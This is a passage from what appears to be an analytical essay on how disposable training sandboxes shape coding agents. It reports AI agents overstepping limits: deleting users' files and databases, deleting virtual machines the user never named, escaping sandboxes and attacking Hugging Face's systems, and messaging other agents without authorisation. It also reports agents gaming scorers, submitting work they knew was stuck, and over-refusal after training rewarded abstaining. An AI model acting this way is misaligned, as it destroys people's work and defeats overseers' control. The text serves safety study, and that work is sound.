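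Training raised the score by 10.0 points in Claude Code but by less in other harnesses. The gain was 3.8 points in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, though the OpenCode gain could be chance. The researchers describe what the model learned as a general planning skill. The results fit that description, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that most of the gain came from practice with Claude Code and a little from better programming.

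Developers' own reports disagree about how well models perform across different harnesses. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that models trained on attempts from one harness did not transfer strongly to others. Training in OpenHands, a harness specialized for software engineering, transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands. A sandbox's harness may therefore affect a model more when the harness is more specialized. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes stable performance across the main coding harnesses, each with its own instructions and tools, and gives this as a reason developers can use the model in more than ten of them.

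Researchers have also tested the fit between model and harness by tuning a harness for one model and then replacing the model. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) used an automatic process to improve a harness for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2. The harness also raised the scores of three other models and of GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at the setting used for tuning and 2.3 points, or two tasks out of 89, at each of the other two. If models did well only with harnesses made for them, some of the five transfers should have lowered the score.

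*VERSE* (2026) found that ten tuned harnesses gave almost no benefit on average when used with a different model. One harness carried over, and it helped most with the model that was worse at basic tool use. It combined reminders to edit the code and run the tests, fixes for two common errors, and an editing tool that receives the new text directly instead of through a shell command. With such a tool, no model has to get the shell's quotation marks right. The harness produced by *VERSE*'s method, which corrected the behaviour of one small model, did not carry over. The editing tool brought no comparable improvement on Terminal-Bench, where the agent already didn't have to pass its edits through shell quoting.

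## Deleting files on machines that belong to someone

Coding agents routinely delete files when they clear out old builds, remove temporary folders or undo edits that broke something. A mistaken deletion in a training sandbox does very little harm, but the same command on a user's computer can destroy work that exists nowhere else.

### Why deletion is nearly free in a sandbox

The training system discards the sandbox after each rollout, so any file the agent deleted is back for the next attempt. In most sandboxes, nobody else edits files during a rollout, so if a file differs from the original, the agent almost certainly changed it.

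This makes some drastic commands safe to use in Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. `git reset --hard` discards every change to recorded files since the last saved version. `git clean -xfd` deletes every file Git has no record of, including those the developer told it to ignore. In a sandbox, an agent that has made a mess of a project can run both and start again, losing little except its own work.

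Now suppose a developer runs the agent on her laptop. An hour ago she began rewriting part of the same project, and she hasn't saved a version in Git. The folder also contains a file of passwords and a small database, which she told Git to ignore so that she wouldn't publish them. The first command discards her rewrite, and the second deletes the passwords and the database. Neither puts anything in the Trash, and Git can't restore work that was never saved in it. Her home folder also contains photographs, tax records and half-written letters, none of which she keeps in Git.

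In some products, an agent's mistakes do little more harm than they would in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the company trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex cloud agent, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and ran each deployed agent in its own cloud container. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that for each cloud task, Codex creates a container and copies the user's repository into it. If the agent ruins the copy, the user loses the work done on that task but still has the original repository.

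When Codex runs on the user's own machine, its default settings confine edits to the current project. That would protect the developer's photographs, but not her unfinished rewrite.

### A simulated user who edits the same files

The best-documented evidence on deletion comes from OpenAI's own training. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands like the two above. As mentioned earlier, it also reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits.

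OpenAI addressed this by adding a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and by rewarding the agent if it finished the rollout without reverting them. The reward was probably essential, because reverting a conflicting edit is often the quickest way to make the tests pass. Without the reward, the simulated user could have given the agent more practice at overwriting people's work. In the toy model of deletion, OpenAI set x to 1 in some rollouts and also made the reward count the user's work.

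This is stronger evidence than any single incident. An incident becomes public because somebody lost something, and nobody knows how many similar sessions ended well. OpenAI could observe rollouts that ended well and ones that didn't. It also found that destructive actions were more likely when another person's edits were present, and most sandboxes contain no such edits.

OpenAI gives no rates, though, so the increase could be large or small. Part of it may also come from greater opportunity, because an agent can't revert a user's edits if there are none. And an agent might overwrite conflicting edits simply because they are in its way, whatever kind of machine it was trained on.

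### What the scores show

To check the effect of the new training, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A perfect score is 1. The table combines results from several system cards.

| Model | What OpenAI says it did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | No simulated user mentioned | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | No simulated user mentioned | 0.70 |
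| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Trained with the simulated user | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Same training | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Same training, plus new instructions in the harness | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Also trained to undo its own changes while protecting a simulated user's | 0.90 |

Adding a simulated user to training had a modest effect at best. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, but GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained 0.04 over its predecessor with no mention of a simulated user. OpenAI then used the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, which gained another 0.01. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases. If there were 100, chance alone would typically shift a score by about 0.04, so none of these gains would mean much by itself.

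The largest gain, 0.12, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. For that model, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) disclosed that the company had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions meant to prevent overwriting, but it didn't list the models. Much of the jump to 0.88 may therefore have come from the instructions rather than from changes to the model itself.

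thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement but pointed out that 88% avoidance still leaves 12% of cases in which the model did not avoid a destructive action. This doesn't mean that 12% of ordinary sessions end in lost work, because the test creates conflicts on purpose and most sessions have none.

A harder test gives more reason to doubt how widely the training carried over. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes long, difficult rollouts in which the agent has to undo its own work without touching the user's. The same four models took both tests:

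| Model | Ordinary test | Harder test: user's work preserved | Harder test: perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the ordinary test but worse on the harder one, where it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. It had been trained to leave a user's edits alone while it worked on something else. That training apparently didn't help it identify whose changes were whose when the task was to remove changes.

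An agent in an ordinary sandbox never has to work out which changes are its own, since it made nearly all of them. It can undo everything and get the right result. On a shared machine it needs a record of its own edits, and over a very long session it may lose that record. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, condenses its history as it goes so that it can keep working beyond the amount of text it can read at once. Some of the failures on the harder test could therefore come from lost information rather than a habit of deleting.

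Training on this specific problem seems to work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to revert its own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work, and perfect reversions rose from 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 52% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these deliberately difficult cases.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the simulated user. Successive models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has published no version trained the same way but without a simulated user, so the scores don't show whether the absence of users from earlier sandboxes caused the problem.

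### A release with less cautious instructions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. It wanted these models to work more independently, so it trained them to avoid overwriting users' data even without the extra cautious instructions.

Sol, the largest, scored 0.83 on avoidance, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. An agent can do well on this measure by hardly doing anything, so OpenAI also counted how often each model finished its task and left the user's data intact. Sol and GPT-5.5 each did both 44% of the time.

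OpenAI describes Sol as still strong at avoiding overwrites. If GPT-5.5 had its instructions to be cautious in this comparison and Sol didn't, a gap of 0.05 would be a fairly good result for Sol's training. But users get the model and its instructions together, and by this measure the new combination was slightly less careful than the old one.

### The July deletions

Within about a week of the release, developers began to report serious data losses. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several of these reports. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, said that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the live production database his users depended on after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for. It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos had been using Codex in full access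 mode and that he wrote that no other model had ever done this to him.

On 16 July Willison (2026) quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI. The company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without the protective restrictions that OpenAI calls its sandbox. Auto review, a feature that checks risky actions and can block them, was also off. In these cases, the model tried to point the `$HOME` setting to a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

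`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up. It normally contains the location of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings. A developer who wants to test a program without disturbing those settings can point `$HOME` to an empty temporary folder, run the test, and then delete the folder.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but this can go wrong in well-known ways. Many harnesses start a new shell for every command, so if the agent changes `$HOME` in one command and deletes `$HOME` in the next, the change is lost and the second command deletes the real home folder. Putting both steps on one line can also fail, because when a new value is written directly in front of a command, bash fills in the old value of `$HOME` before the new one takes effect. No error message appears in either case before the files are gone.

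This account fits Shumer's loss, as Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* observes. It doesn't obviously fit Lemos's, because a production database seldom sits in a developer's home folder, and Lemos says the agent chose to run tests that destroy data. Such tests are normal on a practice database, which the developer can refill afterwards. Sottiaux said only that the `$HOME` mistake was the most common pattern, so both accounts can be true.

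Similar deletions happened before GPT-5.6. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says they asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder and it started deleting the whole C: drive instead. About 700 GB was gone before they noticed. The user named the model as "GPT Codex 5.4". The `$HOME` explanation concerns another model and doesn't account for this case.

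### What OpenAI had measured before the release

Before any of the July reports, OpenAI had evidence that Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5. It had taken partial records of internal coding sessions and had both models continue from the same points. A monitoring model then rated the last turn of each continuation for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

Another model simulated the results of the agents' commands, so no real files were at risk. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI gave a judge, also GPT-5.6 Sol, pairs of one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

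Sol took actions at severity level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling a monitoring system and uploading private data to an unapproved service, so the rate covers much more than deletion. Neither model reached level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

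The company calls the absolute rates low, but they are per turn, and an agent that works for hundreds of turns has hundreds of chances to do something its user would object to.

When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of Sol, it found an increase of similar size, so the simulation probably didn't create the difference. But the company warns that its staff use agents differently from its customers, for example by often running the models at the highest reasoning settings.

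In one recorded case, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

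This was a different kind of failure from the `$HOME` mistake. With `$HOME`, by OpenAI's account, the agent meant to delete a temporary folder and deleted the wrong one. With the virtual machines, it knew it didn't have the machines the user had named and picked others. Better knowledge of the shell might have prevented the first failure, but it would not have prevented the second.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden is allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning settings explains part of the increase, and found that the effects were stronger when the instructions stressed persistence.

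In a test where agents could mishandle a user's changes, Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly in its written reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier for a monitor to detect. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean Sol deleted or reverted more often. It does show that Sol planned at least some of its deletions, so not all of them were mistakes in the sense of slips.

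### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first responded mostly by changing the software around the model. In the statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), Sottiaux said the company was updating the developer message (the instructions that the harness gives the model), steering more users towards safer permission settings, and adding safeguards to the harness. He said the deletions happened "extremely rarely".

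More fixes followed in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Decoder that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI closed a route by which users could end up in full access mode unintentionally. The second fix suggests that some people who lost files may not have chosen to run the agent without protection.

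Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary clean-up, and that it introduced reinforcement learning to reduce destructive behaviour. The training would be the most relevant change, because it is the only one that alters what the model does by default. But the evidence for it is weak, because the summary is short and unsigned, and doesn't specify what the agent practised or which version of the model was trained.

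OpenAI released a new version of Sol on 6 August, but it did not fix the deletions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that release, the update went to ChatGPT, while Codex kept the July versions. Any drop in deletions around that time would therefore more likely come from the checks and instructions in the harness than from a retrained model.

Complaints continued after the fixes, but they are hard to interpret. In a later post in the same forum thread, a user reports that everything in a friend's Documents folder disappeared on 22 September, the day they first used Codex on that Mac. Codex was not in full access mode, and the session log contains no command that deletes or moves the folder, so Codex may not have caused the loss.

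Another complaint concerns a newer model, listed as gpt-6-sol. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger says the agent damaged systemd, the software that starts and manages a Linux server's programs, at a cost of more than $10,000. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story. If it is accurate, the agent caused this damage even though it was working on Linux, probably the operating system it knew best.

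### Mistake, instructions or disposable sandboxes

OpenAI blamed the July deletions on a mistake by the model. It has not traced them to the disposable machines that agents train on, so any such link is an inference.

The inference is reasonable, but it depends on where the sandbox keeps the project files. In many containers they are outside the home folder, which holds little of value. An agent that deleted the home folder there could still pass the tests and earn its full reward, so training wouldn't discourage the error. If the tested files were inside the home folder, the agent would lose its reward for deleting it, and training would discourage the error. OpenAI hasn't published which layout its own sandboxes use.

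On this view, the sandbox would only have failed to give the agent a reason to check what `$HOME` referred to before deleting it. It needn't have given the agent any preference for deleting home folders. Human programmers also forget to check shell variables, and a model could have picked up that error from their code. But most programmers have also lost something they needed, an experience that a sandbox rarely provides.

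Disposable sandboxes are a weaker explanation for why GPT-5.6 overstepped more often than GPT-5.5, since OpenAI presumably trained both models on disposable machines. Between the two models, OpenAI aimed for more autonomy, stopped relying on cautious instructions, and ended up with a more persistent agent. Any of these changes could have exposed existing carelessness. Longer training in the same kind of sandbox could also have made the carelessness worse, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much training either model received.

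## Impossible tasks and nobody to ask

When GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find the three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, it chose three others. Most people would have asked the user first, but an agent in a typical training sandbox has nobody to ask and earns a reward only for finishing. If the task can't be done as set, the agent can earn that reward only through a workaround.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes three kinds of task that an agent shouldn't try to finish. An infeasible task requires something that's missing or an operation that the system doesn't support. An ambiguous task has requirements that conflict or leave too much open. A trap looks workable until a hidden obstacle appears partway through. In each case, the agent should stop and identify the problem.

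### What a score of zero teaches

Suppose a task is impossible, and the agent can either stop and report this or try a workaround, such as editing the test it is supposed to pass. Stopping always scores 0, while the workaround scores 1 in 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise. If the agent tries the workaround with probability p, its expected reward is 0.05p, so training raises p. The difference in expected reward between the two choices is 0.05, compared with 0.04 in the toy model of the leftover folder. With the same step size, 50 updates would raise the probability of trying the workaround from 50% to about 95%.

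If no workaround ever succeeds on an impossible task, every attempt scores 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task. How it handles such tasks then depends on what it learned from possible ones, where stopping also scores 0 but continuing often scores 1.

An agent is also rarely certain that a task is impossible. Let u be the probability that it is, and c the agent's chance of finishing if it isn't. The expected reward is (1 − u) × c for carrying on and 0 for stopping, so even an agent that is 99% sure the task is impossible gets more reward on average by carrying on. On a user's computer, carrying on would often be the wrong choice, because a failed attempt can waste hours or damage something.

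Experiments on mathematics problems support this account. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) compared how often four language models refused unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning, and called the drop in refusals the "hallucination tax."

Agents that carry on with an impossible computer task may also act as if it were possible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that had clear evidence that a goal was out of reach but still made up buttons, filled in the wrong fields, skipped the impossible step or reported success early. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents that worked on an infeasible task until they failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as agents that stopped early, depending on the model.

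### Broken tasks in OpenAI's training

The most detailed evidence from a commercial developer followed a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. OpenAI then searched that model's training for the origins of the behaviour and published the results in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

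Some of the training tasks were accidentally impossible. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access and couldn't open them. It reasoned at length, then tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service meant for something else. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note on the same service, asking other agents to upload it.

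In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a social media site that ran inside the sandbox. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine, found that it had more control than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time. OpenAI states that the model received a positive reward in cases like this, which can reinforce the behaviour.

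Nothing of value was at risk in that sandbox. On a user's computer, overriding the system's protections to correct the time on a post would be a serious overreach for a trivial result, but the reward did not distinguish between the two settings.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it says that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Tasks made impossible on purpose can also be faulty. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct solution could pass and any pass would reveal a workaround. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used the larger of ImpossibleBench's two task collections, but had to leave out 120 of the 696 altered tasks because their test files were broken in other ways.

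OpenAI also had AI monitors reread the reasoning and actions in past rollouts. Out-of-bounds probing became more common during part of a training run that contributed to the research model. It was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or not working.

This is unusually direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit of looking for workarounds. The rise came after pretraining, and OpenAI identified rollouts in which the behaviour earned a reward. But models also become more capable during training, so an agent may probe more later in a run because it has become better at it. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the run without the faulty tasks. Smaller experiments make it plausible that rewards strengthened the habit. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites Denison and colleagues (2024), who found that mild forms of gaming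 a task can generalise to tampering with the reward itself.

Part of this behavior may also come from ordinary text. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none involving this kind of cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. In three open models, it rose as failures accumulated. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, it rose over the turns before a model cheated, and reducing it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. So this activity doesn't always lead to cheating, and the rewards in training may influence whether a model cheats.

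### Colleagues who were not supposed to be there

Some of OpenAI's training tasks let agents delegate work to one another and exchange messages through an official tool. The company found rare cases in which agents without that tool found their own ways to communicate during training. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared location, often as a reminder to itself, and others found it and inferred that other agents were present.

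The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over the training run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious forms, such as passing data to agents working on other tasks, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, which rewards cooperation. If so, agents learned to cooperate in sandboxes they shared with other agents and kept doing so in sandboxes where they were meant to work alone.

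OpenAI didn't test this by training a model without the multi-agent tasks. Cooperation could also have started by chance and spread because it helped agents earn rewards on their own tasks. In either case, the agents that sought help asked one another because no person was available.

### The 198 unsolved tasks

The July incident happened during an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The evaluation has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

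A task that was never solved isn't necessarily impossible, although ExploitGym warned that some might be. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to look around. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, and some of the budgets were far larger than any it offers customers. The 93% shows that trouble was concentrated in tasks the agents couldn't solve, but not how much of it came from impossibility and how much from extra time.

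*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post some results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and submitted the results publicly, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on.

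OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long rollouts, and that training a model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. Some overstepping may therefore happen because the model loses track of a rule rather than because it prefers to break it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the July incident. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those who joined were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in.

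The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it because they thought it would help the group.

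The agents often recognised that the task couldn't be done but kept looking for a way to satisfy the scorer. This fits the account of training given above, since agents rewarded only for passing would be expected to keep trying. The finding differs in emphasis from OpenAI's own account, which describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver.

But the investigation can't show that training was the cause, because the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. These were so many and so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's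 models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000.

### A hundredfold fall

The strongest evidence against a fixed habit comes from a later OpenAI experiment. OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products instead of the brief, generic prompts the company uses in research. OpenAI credits the ChatGPT harness in its announcement and in one part of its technical report, but in another part it credits the Codex harness and calls the experiments preliminary.

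The behaviour depended heavily on context. A different prompt and harness kept the model within bounds nearly every time, so reinforcement learning had not made it unable to respect limits or indifferent to instructions about them.

The model may still have the habit despite the fall, because an instruction can override a default. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. A developer who uses the same model through her own harness may give it no such instruction, and would then get behavior closer to the default. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

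The test covers only break-ins, which a model can easily recognise as forbidden. A model may find it harder to recognise that it shouldn't loosen a failing test or pick a different virtual machine. The July deletions happened in Codex itself, though mostly with its protections switched off.

### Paying agents to stop

The obvious remedy is to give stopping a reward. Suppose training pays s for stopping when a task really is impossible. The agent then does better to stop when

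u × s > (1 − u) × c

With c = 0.5 and s = 1, the agent should stop once its estimate of the chance that the task is impossible exceeds about 33%. With s = 0.1, it should continue until that estimate reaches about 83%. The size of the reward therefore determines how easily the agent gives up.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* describes a version with s = 1. The model earns 1 for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem and nothing for the same reply to an answerable one. This works only if the developer knows which problems are unanswerable. OpenAI's spreadsheet task was impossible by accident, so it would not have been labeled unanswerable, and an agent would have earned nothing for stopping under this scheme.

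Rewarding refusal in general avoids the need for labels, but it can teach a model to refuse almost everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for answers, and a fixed refusal reward of 0.05 led a model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. The training algorithm, GRPO, probably contributed. It compares several attempts at the same question and, in its standard form, divides by the spread of their scores. If every other attempt scores 0, a refusal worth 0.05 is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer worth 1 would be. Once the model refuses nearly everything, it no longer produces the correct answers that could teach it to stop refusing. Training the model to copy examples of refusal led to too few refusals, with rates stuck at around 10–13%.

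Agents can also stop too soon. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent gave up on a photo task that earlier runs had completed, after finding that two programs it looked for weren't installed. The agent could declare a desktop task infeasible, and it did so for all 14 of the infeasible tasks in a set of 50. This is one small test, but it suggests that an agent with an explicit way to stop will often use it correctly.

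A more modest fix is to discard broken attempts. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the scoring software failed or timed out, the model received a 0, as if it had painted badly. The developer, Sergio Paniego, then excluded those attempts from training. This removes the misleading scores but doesn't teach an agent what to do when something breaks on a user's computer.

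After the incident, OpenAI began expanding its use of graders that assess both whether an agent completed a task and how it did so. These graders reward the agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, based on the incident, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, in none. OpenAI also changed Astra's pretraining data and other parts of its training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new graders alone.

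Zero failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a test with 100 cases, for example, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Requests that leave something out

Users seldom set impossible tasks, but they often set vague ones. Turing, a company that sells training environments, built Calendar Gym, in which agents manage several people's calendars. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request named a calendar by its exact identifier, and 41% when it used an ordinary description such as "Bob's project calendar". Some agents took the first match without checking it, and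 others invented calendars that didn't exist.

Turing doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so the figures are only a rough guide. They also don't measure whether agents ask when they should, because the agent has no way to ask. It can only list the available tools and use them, and the tools only operate calendars. Many of the failures were probably failures to look things up, since the agent can list the calendars and work out which one the user means.

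Turing's example reward for this environment may even discourage checking. It gives 1 point for success, subtracts 0.5 for failure, and adds 0.2 for using fewer than five steps. An agent that takes extra steps to confirm which calendar Bob meant can earn less than one that guesses correctly.

A more demanding test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), gives agents somebody to ask. Trained annotators hid three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. An agent can't find the missing details by searching and has to ask a simulated person, played by a language model, who answers only questions that target one of those details.

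The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
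| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The design exaggerates the drop because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 41% of the time. But these models were far below 80%, and on the software tasks none of them asked about even half of the gaps.

The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and built on wrong assumptions. Claude often did notice, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The calculation above would predict this behavior from an agent trained where submitting might earn a score and stopping never does, though the study didn't examine how any of these models had been trained.

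Most gaps became visible only once the work was under way, so asking for everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When Claude had only the task description and no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the attempt, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had uncovered, but nothing for finishing the task.

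They trained it on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others in each field. After training, the model found more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. With 30 test tasks, chance could shift a success rate by several points, but improvement in both directions suggests the model learned something more general than which details database users forget.

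The reward favors asking questions. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or up to 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. Few users would welcome six questions for every one that mattered. Every training task also had gaps, so the model never practised on a complete request. An agent trained this way could acquire a new sandbox habit of assuming that something is always missing.

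*Asking What Matters* (2026) gives an example of such a habit. The researchers removed details from real GitHub issues and trained Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples of questions about what was missing. The model then often asked generic questions or asked about details already in the description. The researchers used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues to correct both faults.

An agent can ask good questions without becoming slower to work with. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a model only for the quality of its clarifying questions. The model also completed more tasks, and its conversations became shorter.

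Some of the improvement doesn't require training. *CONTRA* (2026) adds a procedure to the harness for finding choices that would change how the finished code behaves, and asking the user only about those the earlier conversation doesn't settle. This improved the questions of all four coding agents tested. At least part of the shortfall therefore comes from agents' default behavior, since they already had the ability to ask.

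Commercial agents have started to make asking less disruptive. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a Codex user a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer on consequential ones. OpenAI's examples of this don't show how often the model recognises that a decision is consequential.

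## Whether agents take real machines for tests

An agent that has worked only in sandboxes may mistake a user's computer for another sandbox and delete a folder for that reason, rather than out of habit.

In the toy model of the leftover folder, an agent that valued the user's work would delete the folder without inspecting it only if it were more than 96% sure it was in a sandbox. Deleting without inspecting is worth 0.80 in a sandbox and −0.20 on a user's machine. If q is the probability the agent gives to being on a user's machine, the expected value of deleting this way is 0.80(1 − q) − 0.20q, or 0.80 − q. Inspecting first is worth 0.76 in both places, so deleting without inspecting is better only when q is below 0.04.

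An agent acting on belief should respond differently from one acting on habit when told clearly that the machine is real. If the agent accepts the statement, q rises to nearly 1. An agent acting on belief then starts inspecting folders, but one acting on habit (w = 0 in the toy model) still deletes 94% of them without looking inside. The closest test of these predictions involves much worse conduct than deleting a folder.

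### An attack during a British test

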